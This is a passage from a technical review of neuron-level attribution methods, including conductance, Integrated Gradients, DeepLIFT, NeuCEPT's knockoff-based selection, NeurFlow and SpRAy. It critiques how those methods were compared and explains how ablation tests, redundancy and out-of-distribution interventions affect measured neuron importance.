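Passemiers and colleagues had less encouraging results with artificial data in which they knew the relevant input features. In one task, the label depended on whether two features placed a point on a ring, and up to 2,046 other features were random. On average over different numbers of features, Saliency ranked 25.8% of the relevant features in the top two, while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT each ranked 24.2% there. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, found both features every time. The poor results were partly due to the neural networks, which did little better than chance once there were more than 32 features. Averaging scores over more examples can't reveal the relevant features if the network hasn't learned which ones matter.

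### Neurons that matter to every class

A neuron can have a high total for a class without being specific to that class. Dhamdhere and colleagues found a filter that responds to glare and another that responds to red areas, each with high conductance on images with different labels. Filters like these can rank near the top for many classes.

Subtracting scores for other classes helps to remove them. One way is to score the same images for a different output, which extends the adjustment that Shrikumar and colleagues propose for DeepLIFT to a whole class. For cat images, we take each neuron's total for the "cat" logit and subtract its total for the "dog" logit, or its average total over all other classes. This also cancels the artificial term in the altered classifier. For gradients, Integrated Gradients and conductance, we can get the same result in one calculation by computing signed scores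 for the difference between the two logits.

Leino and colleagues use the difference between two class outputs to find what distinguishes similar classes. When they compared "sports car" with "convertible" in VGG16, the most influential channel in one convolutional layer responded mostly to the top of the car.

The other way is to change both the images and the output, by subtracting the neuron's mean score for "dog" on dog images from its mean score for "cat" on cat images. This can give a different result from subtracting the scores for the two logits on the same images. Suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer has a weight of 1 for every class, an activation of 5 on cat images and an activation of 1 on all others. Its mean score is 5 for "cat" and 1 for each other class, so subtracting the class means leaves 4. But the neuron raises all logits equally and never affects a probability,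 so subtracting the scores on the same cat images correctly gives 0. To find out why the network prefers "cat", we need to compare outputs on the same images. Comparing class means instead finds neurons whose contributions are typical of cat images.

The result also depends on which other classes we compare with. A neuron that detects fur contributes little to the difference between "cat" and "dog" but a lot to the difference between "cat" and "shovel". If we compare "cat" only with other furry animals, the neuron may drop out of the ranking even though the network needs it to recognise cats.

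An experiment in *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) illustrates how much contrast can matter. The paper ranks neurons by "impact", the absolute value of a neuron's own output on a given text. Impact uses no gradient and doesn't refer to any answer, so it is closer to activation than to an attribution score. The experiment compared three ways of choosing 28 neurons (25 according to a table in the paper) to switch off in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model. The texts came from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a story.

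| How the neurons were chosen | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons switched off | 60.6% | – |
| At random | 60.5% | 0.1 |
| Highest mean impact | 60.3% | 0.3 |
| Largest difference in mean impact between HellaSwag and random texts | 42.8% | 17.8 |

The neurons with the highest mean impact were hardly more important than random ones, while the neurons chosen by contrast were crucial. But the neurons chosen by contrast weren't specific to HellaSwag. Accuracy fell by 14.0 points on HellaSwag and by 34.3 points, to 2.0%, on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The model needs these neurons for many tasks, so a large difference between two sets of examples doesn't establish that a neuron matters for only one of them.

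## The NeuCEPT study and its four comparison methods

A class total adds up a neuron's contributions without recording which images they came from. That information mattered most to Vu and colleagues, who designed NeuCEPT to find out whether a network that gives two images the same label has processed them in the same way.

NeuCEPT calls the way a network processes an image its mechanism and models it as a hidden variable with a few possible values. In one illustration, the mechanism behind the "goldfish" predictions of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, is either 0 or 1, and each value produces its own pattern of activations. Nobody can observe the mechanism directly, but a neuron that is active under one value and inactive under the other shows which value it has. NeuCEPT selects a small set of such neurons, called critical neurons, and groups the images of a class by the activations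 of those neurons.

Researchers can use the groups to identify predictions to distrust. Vu and colleagues applied NeuCEPT to CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Of the network's 2,978 pneumonia predictions, 60.6% were correct, but NeuCEPT found a group of 150 in which only 36.7% were. For the false positives, the network generally relied on features outside the lungs.

### How NeuCEPT selects neurons

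NeuCEPT measures the information that neurons carry, not the amount they contribute to the output. The entropy H of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, in bits. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits for a digit that is equally likely to be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The mutual information between A and B is the amount by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B:

I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A).

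The first step is to collect images of one class and record their activations. Write Z_l^S for the activations of a set S of neurons in layer l, and Y for the logit of the class. In the last hidden layer, the critical neurons are the set with the most information about Y. In each earlier layer, they are the set with the most information about the critical neurons one layer up:

S_l = the set S that maximises I(Z_l^S ; Z_{l+1}^{S_{l+1}}).

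The search also needs a limit on the size of S. Adding a neuron never reduces mutual information, so without a limit the whole layer would always be a solution.

Since all the images come from one class, the uncertainty in this formula comes from variation within the class. A neuron with the same activation on every image has zero mutual information with any variable, even if it adds a lot to the logit.

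Searching all possible sets of neurons is infeasible for a large layer, so Vu and colleagues use the Markov blanket. The Markov blanket of Y in a layer is the smallest set of neurons whose activations contain all the information the layer has about Y.

The small network from the earlier sections, with h1 = x, h2 = ReLU(2x − 1) and output min(1, h1 + h2), shows how this differs from attribution. For inputs between 0 and 1, the Markov blanket of the output is h1 alone, because h1 equals x, which determines both h2 and the output. h2 alone wouldn't be enough, since it is 0 for every x below 1/2 while the output varies. Yet Integrated Gradients along the straight line gives h2 half the credit, and conductance gives it a third.

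Vu and colleagues assume that the blanket is unique, which holds under mild conditions on the activations. Redundant neurons can break these conditions. If one neuron's activation is always twice another's, either could equally well be in the blanket.

Following the formula layer by layer would require finding the blanket of a whole group of neurons at each step. This takes far too many samples because the group can have a huge number of joint patterns. Vu and colleagues prove that, in any layer, the set found by the layer-by-layer search would contain the blanket of the logit Y. NeuCEPT can therefore search each layer directly for the blanket of Y. Neurons in this blanket are not wrongly included, but the direct search may miss other neurons in the larger set.

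### Knockoffs and clustering

To estimate the blanket, NeuCEPT uses Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method by Candès and colleagues for choosing relevant variables from many candidates. The method creates a synthetic copy of every neuron, called a knockoff. The knockoffs vary together in the same way as the real neurons, and swapping any neuron with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution unchanged. But the method generates the knockoffs without using Y, so they carry no information about Y beyond what the real neurons provide.

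The method then computes an importance measure for each neuron and for its knockoff. The difference between the two is W_j. If neuron j is outside the blanket, it has no advantage over its knockoff, so W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of neurons with W_j ≤ −t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant neurons have W_j ≥ t. The method finds the smallest threshold t above zero for which

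(1 + number of neurons with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of neurons with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q,

and selects the neurons with W_j ≥ t. On average, at most a fraction q of the selected neurons are then false discoveries, so the precision is at least 1 − q.

Suppose q = 0.2. If ten neurons have W_j ≥ t and one has W_j ≤ −t, the ratio is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2, and the method can select the ten. Because of the 1 added to the count in the numerator, the method selects either at least five neurons or none at this q.

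The guarantee depends on knockoffs that match the joint distribution of the real activations. Researchers have to estimate this distribution, which is harder for ReLU layers because many of their activations are exactly zero.

The guarantee also concerns the logit's Markov blanket, which need not contain the neurons that reveal the mechanism. Suppose half the images in a class reach a logit of 10 through neuron A, and the other half reach it through neuron B. The activations of A and B reveal the mechanism perfectly, but the logit's Markov blanket is empty because the logit never varies. This example is extreme because real logits vary, and both neurons may then help predict the logit.

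In the last step, a clustering algorithm groups the images by their activations on the selected neurons. Each cluster is NeuCEPT's estimate of one mechanism. Vu and colleagues present this step as a heuristic, and the precision guarantee doesn't cover it.

### The case for borrowing four methods

Vu and colleagues explain in an appendix that they borrowed the four attribution methods because they knew of no existing work on their problem. For each method, they used the neurons with the highest class totals in place of NeuCEPT's critical neurons.

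The statement is too broad if it refers to finding neurons that matter for a class. Conductance and the class experts both date from 2018. *Neuron Shapley* measures each neuron's contribution to a chosen aspect of performance, such as accuracy or fairness. *Neural Response Interpretation Through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) selects critical neurons by their contribution to the network's response and has public code. None of these methods is designed to find mechanisms, but neither are the four from Captum. Conductance would have been especially easy to add because Captum includes it.

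Researchers had already looked for different strategies a model uses to make the same prediction, but not for a small set of neurons that reveals them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes a map of pixel scores for each image in a class and then clusters the maps. It computes them with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the output back through the model to the pixels.

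SpRAy found four strategies that a classifier trained on the PASCAL VOC photographs used to recognise "horse". One used the horse and rider, and another used hurdles and other surroundings of the sport. The other two used a source tag, a line of text in about a fifth of the horse pictures, with one strategy for portrait pictures and the other for landscape. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by editing images. Removing the tag from a horse picture greatly weakened the prediction, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

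The same paper gives an example of how averaging individual maps loses information. A network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, but the average map highlighted the centre of the image.

Stano, Benesova and Marták (2020) came closer to NeuCEPT in *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis* because they used activations of hidden neurons. For each neuron, they recorded the activations on all training images of a class and described their distribution as a mixture of two bell curves, since they had seen at most two peaks in such distributions. They then gave each image a binary code that shows which curves its activations fall under, and used the similarity between codes as a measure of how similar the images are for the network.

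Stano and colleagues tested the codes on brain scans with constructed subclasses, such as Alzheimer's disease with a particular kind of tissue loss. They checked whether the scans with the most similar codes came from the same subclass, and they report that the method can detect distinct prediction strategies. We would expect a neuron that reveals a mechanism with two values to show two peaks within one class. But the method's purpose was to retrieve similar scans for a doctor, so it has no step that picks out a few critical neurons.

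The claim of no existing work therefore holds for NeuCEPT's exact combination of goals, which is to select neurons because they reveal mechanisms.

### Networks with known subclasses

A test of mechanism discovery needs networks whose mechanisms are known. Vu and colleagues created them by training each network twice. They first trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, to recognise the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and then to distinguish only even digits from odd ones. They trained VGG11, a larger network, first on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and then to distinguish animals from objects.

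The researchers expect the network to keep some of its earlier knowledge. A LeNet that has learned to tell 2 from 8 should still process them differently when both are just labeled "even". If so, the digits act as known mechanisms within the class "even", and good critical neurons should separate them. Neither the network's second task nor the clustering uses the digit labels, so the researchers can keep them for scoring.

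The score is the average entropy of the original labels within each cluster, giving larger clusters more weight. A lower score is better. The table shows some possible results for the class "even" when the five digits are equally common.

| Clusters | Calculation | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All five digits together | log₂ 5 | 2.32 bits |
| {0} and {2, 4, 6, 8} | 1/5 × 0 + 4/5 × 2 | 1.60 bits |
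| {0, 2} and {4, 6, 8} | 2/5 × 1 + 3/5 × 1.585 | 1.35 bits |
| One cluster for each digit | 0 | 0 bits |

Clusters that each contain the five digits in equal proportions also score 2.32, because knowing the cluster then says nothing about the digit.

The number of clusters limits how low the entropy can go. Two clusters can provide at most 1 bit of information, so they can't bring the entropy below 1.32 bits. Giving every image its own cluster brings the entropy to 0 without revealing anything. Comparing methods is therefore meaningful only if they use the same number of clusters or the same rule for choosing it. The two datasets also have different entropy scales. CIFAR-10 contains six kinds of animal and four kinds of object, so the entropy with no information is 2.58 bits for "animal" and 2 bits for "object".

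A low entropy shows that the chosen neurons carry information about the digit, but not that the network uses this information to decide between even and odd. The pixels contain all the information about the digit, and early layers may preserve most of it whatever the later layers do. A set of neurons could therefore separate the digits well yet have no role in the prediction.

The opposite error is also possible, because digits only stand in for mechanisms. The second round of training may have merged the processing of two digits. The network may also process one digit in two ways, for example by handling a 4 with an open top differently from a 4 with a closed one. In either case, a method that found the real mechanisms would score worse than one that only separated the digits.

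### Entropy and noise results

Vu and colleagues report that NeuCEPT consistently detects the mechanisms they trained into the networks. Clusters based on the neurons it identified generally had lower entropy than clusters based on the class totals. The results are given as plots, which show the direction of the differences more clearly than their exact size.

A second test measures how much the prediction depends on the selected neurons by adding noise to all the others and checking how accurate the network remains. If accuracy stays high, the selected neurons carry most of the information the later layers use. NeuCEPT also did well on this test, but on input pixels it performed about the same as the comparison methods.

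The noise test is closer to the original purpose of the four methods than the entropy test is, since it rewards neurons that the output depends on. An advantage for NeuCEPT is therefore harder to explain here, especially over Saliency. If the noise is small, independent and equally strong for every neuron, with variance σ², then its effect on the output has a variance of roughly

σ² · Σ_j (∂g/∂h_j)², summed over the unprotected neurons.

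For one image and one output, protecting the neurons with the largest gradients, which Saliency ranks highest, makes this sum as small as it can be for a given number of protected neurons. Over a class, ranking neurons by their total absolute gradients should still come close. If Saliency did clearly worse, the noise may have been too strong for this approximation, or its strength may have differed between neurons. The ranking may also have used signed gradients, which would put neurons with strong negative effects at the bottom.

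The near-tie on pixels fits the history of the four methods, which researchers had designed and tested for pixels. It also fits the MNIST data, in which digits are centred and similar in size. A pixel's role therefore varies less between images than it does in ordinary photographs, so adding up pixel scores across images loses less information.

### Running times

In LeNet's third convolutional layer, NeuCEPT took 3.18 seconds per iteration, while the four comparison methods took between 17.35 and 79.59 seconds, so NeuCEPT seems to be at least five times faster. These times are for the network that had earlier been trained on ten digits.

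But NeuCEPT's results come from 50 iterations, which take about 159 seconds at 3.18 seconds each. That is twice as long as the slowest comparison method and nine times as long as the fastest. Vu and colleagues also ran the methods on different hardware, so the second comparison isn't reliable either.

The slowest of the four methods took less than five times as long as the fastest, which is surprisingly close given that Integrated Gradients needs 50 times as many gradients as Saliency by default. Loading data and other fixed overhead may account for much of the time, or the software may have processed many steps at once.

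The ratio could also change in a larger layer. Knockoffs have to reproduce how neurons vary together, and the number of neuron pairs grows with the square of the layer's size. The example layer with 12,288 neurons has about 75 million pairs. Gradient methods avoid this growth because one backward pass covers the whole layer.

### Why class totals are at a disadvantage

Class totals tend to rank neurons higher when they contribute similarly to every image, while NeuCEPT's entropy measure ranks them higher when they vary within the class. The earlier example with neurons P, Q and R showed this difference using made-up scores.

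Suppose two neurons in the last hidden layer each feed into the "even" logit with a weight of 1, and both are 0 on the reference input. Integrated Gradients then gives each neuron a score equal to its activation. The "even" class has 100 images of each digit.

| Neuron | Score on 0 and 6 | Score on 2, 4 and 8 | Class total | Entropy after clustering by this neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 2,500 | 2.32 bits |
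| B | 6 | 0 | 1,200 | 1.35 bits |

Neuron A's total is more than twice B's, but A carries no information about the digit. Neuron B separates 0 and 6 from the rest, which is the best that one split of the five digits can achieve. To overtake A, B would have to score above 12.5 on each of 0 and 6, and a neuron that responds to only one digit would have to score above 25. Saliency scores A and B equally because both gradients are 1.

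NeuCEPT's objective selects B. Within the class, the logit is 11 on images of 0 and 6 and 5 on images of 2, 4 and 8, so B determines the logit and A has zero mutual information with it. Yet A is more important to the network, because without it the logit for 2, 4 and 8 falls from 5 to 0.

The disadvantage shrinks as a researcher selects more neurons. Keeping both A and B gives clusters as good as B alone, because A adds no variation. In a real network, few neurons are as constant as A, so the neurons with the highest class totals will usually include some that vary. The example shows why choosing neurons by class total can work badly for this task, but not how much of the gap in the plots this effect causes.

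Vu and colleagues write that attribution methods can technically be extended to neurons, but that it is unclear how to use them to identify mechanisms, and that a high attribution score doesn't imply that a neuron can identify mechanisms. The comparison supports this position, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that NeuCEPT is better than the four methods at finding important neurons in general, because only the noise test addresses that question.

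For the ImageNet classes "goldfish" and "bee", the NeuCEPT paper shows that individual neurons with high activations need not distinguish between mechanisms. These examples select neurons by activation level, which is a different ranking from any of the four methods, so they also don't show whether those methods find neurons that distinguish between mechanisms.

The comparison is difficult to repeat because the paper doesn't state which reference inputs were used for the three methods that need them, whether the scores kept their signs, or which Captum classes computed the scores. As the earlier sections showed, each of these choices can change how the neurons rank. Vu and colleagues have published NeuCEPT's source code on GitHub, which is the natural place to look for the missing settings.

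### A later comparison with knockoff scores

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), a later study, tested knockoff scores and attribution scores on a different task and got the opposite result. It aimed to find which channels in one layer determine what a chosen neuron in a later layer responds to. My T. Thai, who co-created NeuCEPT, also co-authored this study, so the result doesn't come from a rival group, though it does support the method the study proposes.

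NeurFlow describes a neuron by the 50 image patches that activate it most. To score the channels in the layer below, it applies Integrated Gradients along a straight line from zero activations, sums each channel's signed scores over positions and patches, and ranks the channels by the size of this total. This is effectively a class total, computed over patches instead of the images of a class.

For the test, Cao and colleagues switched off random sets of up to 50 channels and measured how many of the 50 patches stayed in the neuron's top 50. They then calculated how closely the loss of patches correlated with the scores of the switched-off channels, using ten target neurons and 500 random sets. Across the last ten layers of ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, two image classifiers, Integrated Gradients had consistently high correlations, and Gradient SHAP's were comparable. Knockoff scores did poorly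 compared with the attribution methods.

This test favours attribution, and the entropy test favours NeuCEPT, because each measures roughly what the favoured method is designed to score. Switching a channel off measures its contribution, whereas a knockoff score measures whether the channel carries information that the others lack. Two channels that duplicate each other can both contribute a lot and still have low knockoff scores, because neither adds information beyond the other. Knockoffs are also used to choose a set with few false discoveries, and that guarantee does not cover whether W_j ranks the chosen neurons by importance.

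Cao and colleagues also compared the neurons that three methods select for a class. Each method selected the same number, so the F₁ score in the table is the share of selected neurons that two methods have in common. Each score is an average over ten random classes and all layers. NeuronMCT is the method from *Neural Response Interpretation Through the Lens of Critical Pathways*.

| Pair of methods | ResNet50 | GoogLeNet |
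|---|---|---|
| NeuronMCT and NeurFlow | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| NeurFlow and NeuCEPT | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The two methods that measure contributions select about three-quarters of the same neurons, while NeuCEPT shares about half of its selection with each. We would expect this if information and contribution overlap but aren't the same. The table doesn't show which selection is better.

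In a smaller experiment on misclassified images from three classes, Cao and colleagues took the top 16 channels from each method in a late layer of ResNet50, sorted them into groups, and switched off the two groups that best matched the image. For "bald eagle" and "great white shark", switching off NeuCEPT's groups had no effect on the prediction, while switching off NeurFlow's groups changed it substantially. For "bee", both had an effect. The experiment covered only three classes and used NeurFlow's own procedure to group both sets of channels, so it shows at most that NeuCEPT's neurons sometimes have little influence on a particular prediction.

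Their running times are easier to interpret than those in the NeuCEPT study. The knockoff software they used, KnockPy, doesn't run on GPUs, so they ran every method on a CPU, with 50 images and all layers of GoogLeNet. Integrated Gradients took much less time than Gradient SHAP and SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient SHAP usually needs less computation than Integrated Gradients, so the settings probably affected these times more than the choice of method did.

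### What a fair comparison would include

The most important change would be to use attribution scores before adding them up. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes SpRAy as a general method of computing an explanation for each example, normalising it, and clustering the results. It works with any attribution method, including Integrated Gradients. At a hidden layer, each image would have a list of scores, one per neuron, and the clusters of these lists would be the estimated mechanisms. In the example above, A's scores are the same on every image, so B's scores alone would determine the clusters. Normalising keeps images with large logits from dominating, but dividing each list by its total would also make A's share vary between digits.

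This version finds mechanisms without selecting neurons. To get a short list of neurons too, a researcher could look for those whose scores fall into two separate groups, much as Stano and colleagues looked for two peaks in activations. Or they could cluster the images first and then rank neurons by how well their scores separate the clusters. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) ranks whole classes by how separable their clusters are, using Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them. The same ratio could be used to rank neurons. Ranking by variance alone would work poorly, because a neuron can vary for reasons unrelated to the mechanism.

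The comparison also needs simple controls: a random set of neurons of the same size, the neurons whose activations vary most within the class, and the whole layer without any selection. If clustering by the whole layer separates the digits as well as clustering by NeuCEPT's neurons, the selection makes the result more compact but adds no information. All methods should use the same number of neurons and the same rule for the number of clusters. It would also help to try more than one clustering algorithm. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the paper that introduced SpRAy gives no explicit reason for preferring spectral clustering to the alternatives.

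Besides training a network twice, it would be useful to have a way to know the answer in advance that doesn't depend on what the network remembers. The reproducibility study uses a version of MNIST in which half the zeros are red and all other digits are white. A network can recognise the red zeros by colour but has to recognise the white ones by shape. The researcher can check whether the network uses colour by recolouring a red zero white, or a white 3 red, and seeing whether the prediction changes. Like adding the source tag to the Ferrari, this tests whether the network uses the difference between two groups of images, which entropy can't do.

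Finally, the results should cover several training runs, because two networks with the same accuracy can distribute computation differently across their neurons. Knockoffs and Gradient SHAP also involve randomness, so they need several runs on each network. Running times should be measured on one machine and cover every step from the images to the final list of neurons, including all 50 iterations if the reported results use them.

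## Testing neuron scores by switching neurons off

A neuron's true importance isn't known, so researchers check attribution scores by ablation. They replace a neuron's activation with another value and see whether the output changes as much as the score predicts. NeuCEPT's noise test was one version of this, and each version has its own definition of importance.

| What the researcher does | Which neurons count as important |
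|---|---|
| Sets one neuron to zero | those whose absence changes the output while all the others are present |
| Sets a group to zero | groups that the output depends on, whatever each member does |
| Sets a neuron to its mean | those whose variation between images changes the output |
| Sets a neuron to its value on a reference input | those whose change from the reference input changes the output |
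| Adds noise to a neuron | those through which a disturbance reaches the output |
| Removes everything except a chosen group | groups that are enough to produce the output |

Measuring the drop in the logit captures effects that accuracy misses, because accuracy changes only when the predicted class does. If the logit for "cat" is 4 above the next highest, removing one neuron that contributes 3 to that lead doesn't change the prediction, but removing two such neurons does.

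### What replaces the activation

Zero is the most common replacement value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a network. The usual alternative is to set a component to its mean output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that this removes only the variation around the mean, while setting the component to zero removes the mean as well.

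Choosing zero ablation or mean ablation can reverse a ranking. In the previous section's example, neuron A had an activation of 5 on every even digit, and neuron B had an activation of 6 on images of 0 and 6 and 0 on the other even digits. Both fed into the "even" logit with a weight of 1. Setting A to zero lowers the logit by 5 on every image, while setting B to zero lowers it by 2.4 on average, so A ranks first. If we set each neuron to its class mean instead, A stays at 5 and the logit doesn't change. B moves to 2.4, which lowers the logit by 3.6 on images of 0 and 6 and raises it by 2.4 on the others, so B ranks first. In this example, zero ablation matches the class totals, and mean ablation matches NeuCEPT's choice.

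Methods that measure change from a reference input are best tested by setting neurons to their activations on that input. For example, a neuron with a weight of 3 might have an activation of 1.0 on the image and 0.9 on a black reference. Integrated Gradients gives it a score of 0.3. Returning the neuron to 0.9 lowers the logit by the same amount, but setting it to zero lowers the logit by 3, which makes the score look ten times too small.

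Results from language models suggest that the choice of replacement value matters more in some tests than in others. In *Through the Looking Glass*, zero, mean and resampled values (taken from another input) gave results within seven percentage points of each other when the test removed the important components. When the test kept only those components, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zero and 3% with resampling. Zero preserved the prediction more often because it also removed the many components that make the predicted word less likely. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found the same top-ranked group of components in GPT-2 small with zero, mean and swapped values, although the size of the effects differed.

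### One filter at a time

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on GoogLeNet with 100 ImageNet images. For each image, they switched off the ten filters with the highest conductance, one at a time, by setting each filter's bias to minus infinity, which makes all its ReLU outputs zero. They measured how closely the scores correlated with the drops in the logit of the predicted class, and repeated the process for three other measures. They ran a similar test with 100 inputs to their sentiment network.

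| Score | Correlation on ImageNet | Correlation on sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed conductance, but gradient × activation did better on both networks. They think its high correlation is partly an artefact of removing filters one at a time. Removing one filter and leaving the others alone is much like computing a gradient with a large step, and gradient × activation is a first-order estimate of the effect of removing it. Conductance instead measures a filter's share of the total change in the network's output between the reference input and the image.

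The small network, with h1 = x, h2 = ReLU(2x − 1) and output min(1, h1 + h2), shows the problem at x = 1. Gradient × activation gives both neurons a score of 0, which matches the effect of removing either one alone. The conductances of 2/3 and 1/3 look wrong by this test, even though they add up to the output of 1 and the gradient × activation scores add up to 0. Still, the high correlation is an advantage for a researcher who wants to know what removing a single filter would do.

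The correlations for activation are low because activations in a ReLU network are never negative, while a filter can raise or lower the output. In the sentiment network, positive and negative effects largely cancelled on most inputs. According to Dhamdhere and colleagues, internal influence has a negative correlation because one of the factors it leaves out, the input word vectors, has mostly negative values.

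The test examines only ten of 5,484 filters per image, so it can miss important filters that a method ranks too low. If each measure supplied its own top ten, as the description suggests, the four correlations also cover different filters. Doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged, so it can't show whether the scores add up to the right total.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also removed filters cumulatively, starting with the highest conductance, until the prediction changed. This took 3.7 filters on average and 16 at most, with ten or fewer being enough for 97 of the 100 images. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. This is strong evidence for conductance over internal influence, but the comparison doesn't include gradient × activation, conductance's closest competitor.

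### A tenth of a layer at once

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje switched off groups of neurons in a network that classifies MNIST digits. For each image, they selected the 10% of a layer's neurons whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, and set them to their black-image values. They compared the resulting change in the output with the sum of these neurons' scores. The output was the logit of the top class minus the mean logit over all classes. The table shows the mean absolute error and the running times.

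| Method | Error, first convolutional layer | Error, second convolutional layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 s |
| Gradient × change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |
| Neuron Integrated Gradients (conductance), 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |

Default DeepLIFT has a 43% lower error than conductance in the second layer and an 8% lower error in the first. DeepLIFT with Rescale alone does no better than the other methods, so the advantage comes from RevealCancel, which the default uses in the fully connected layers. Captum doesn't support RevealCancel, so the second row is the better guide to `LayerDeepLift` and to the NeuCEPT comparison, which used Captum.

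The other three methods have almost the same error, possibly because the reference input is black. Dimming a digit towards black hardly changes which ReLUs are active if the biases are small, so the gradient stays nearly constant along the path and the three formulas give nearly the same scores. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje warn against expecting such close agreement elsewhere, and generally advise against using gradient × change in activation because of saturation.

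This test uses the same neurons for every method, and its error measure is sensitive to scale. But it checks only the sum of the scores, so a low error doesn't guarantee a good ranking. If a method scores one removed neuron 10 too high and another 10 too low, the errors cancel, even if the two neurons are in the wrong order.

### Redundancy and interaction

Ablating neurons one at a time gives results consistent with ablating them together only when their effects are additive. The table shows three functions of two neurons. The first comes from the Saliency section, the second is the small network at x = 1, and the third is the minimum from the DeepLIFT section.

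| Output | Activations | Drop without the first | Drop without the second | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5a + 0.5b | 0.1 and 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| min(1, h1 + h2) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| min(a, b) | 5 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two neurons in the small network are redundant. In the third function, the output needs both neurons, so ablating either one removes the entire output.

If the reference input sets both neurons to zero, completeness requires their scores to add up to the joint drop in the last column. The drops from ablating each neuron alone add up to the joint drop only in the first row, so in the other two rows no pair of scores can match both the single drops and the joint drop. An attribution method, a single ablation and a group ablation can therefore all disagree even when every calculation is correct.

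Real networks can be highly redundant. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and removed neurons cumulatively. They had to remove about 250 of the most informative neurons from a hidden layer of 500 before the network could no longer classify images. Yet 100 of those neurons were enough for full performance, so most of the 250 would probably look unimportant if removed one at a time.

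Interactions also make it harder to predict the effect of switching off a larger group from individual scores. When Cao and colleagues switched off one channel at a time, the effects correlated with the Integrated Gradients scores at above 0.6 in every layer they tested. The correlation fell as they increased the group size to 50 channels.

Measuring each component again after removing others can reveal redundant ones. In the small network, removing h2 has an effect only once h1 is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this idea to find backup components in GPT-2 small. Its ranking scored between 0.94 and 0.97 across four replacement values, while a ranking from single ablations scored between 0.60 and 0.75. Choosing a better replacement value therefore didn't solve the redundancy problem.

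*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) proposes a stricter definition of importance for components of a network's weights. A set of components is unimportant on an input only if we can remove any of them, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. In the small network at x = 1, this definition allows either h1 or h2 to be unimportant, but not both. It doesn't determine which one, so even a strict definition can allow more than one valid list of important neurons.

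Retraining after ablation measures whether the rest of the network can learn to work without the removed parts. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this with individual weights, which they call "weight-level neurons". After they removed the largest 10% of weights and retrained, accuracy stayed 10–20% below the original. The lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and the network recovered almost fully from losing the other large weights. They treat a weight's effect on accuracy, its sensitivity to perturbation and how hard it is to replace after retraining as separate measures of importance.

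### Activations that no image produces

Ablation changes only some of a layer's activations, which can create a combination that no image produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that replacing individual activations with values from other inputs will eventually do this for almost any shape of the natural range. Suppose the activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius r. Taking each neuron's activation from a different point on the edge can give a point √2 · r from the centre, outside the circle. The exception is a box-shaped range aligned with the neurons, where any mix of individually normal values stays inside the box.

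Grant and colleagues call such a change harmless if the later layers ignore it and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use. A small change to our network shows how this can mislead. Let the output be

min(1, h1 + h2) − ReLU(h2 − h1).

For inputs from 0 to 1, h2 never exceeds h1, so the new term is zero and the network behaves as before. But if we set h1 to zero at x = 1, the new term becomes 1 and the output falls from 1 to 0. Ablation now makes h1 look essential, although removing h1 from the original network had no effect. Conductance still gives 2/3 and 1/3, because it uses only activations from inputs between 0 and 1.

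Removing neurons can also activate others. A neuron that computes ReLU(b − a) is inactive when a = 3 and b = 2, but setting a to zero gives it an activation of 2. *Neural Response Interpretation Through the Lens of Critical Pathways* demonstrates this effect in VGG-16 with a pruning algorithm that deliberately removes active neurons while trying to preserve the output. Of the 10% of neurons the algorithm kept, about 69% had been inactive on the original image. A test that keeps only a chosen group of neurons can therefore succeed by using neurons that played no part in the original prediction.

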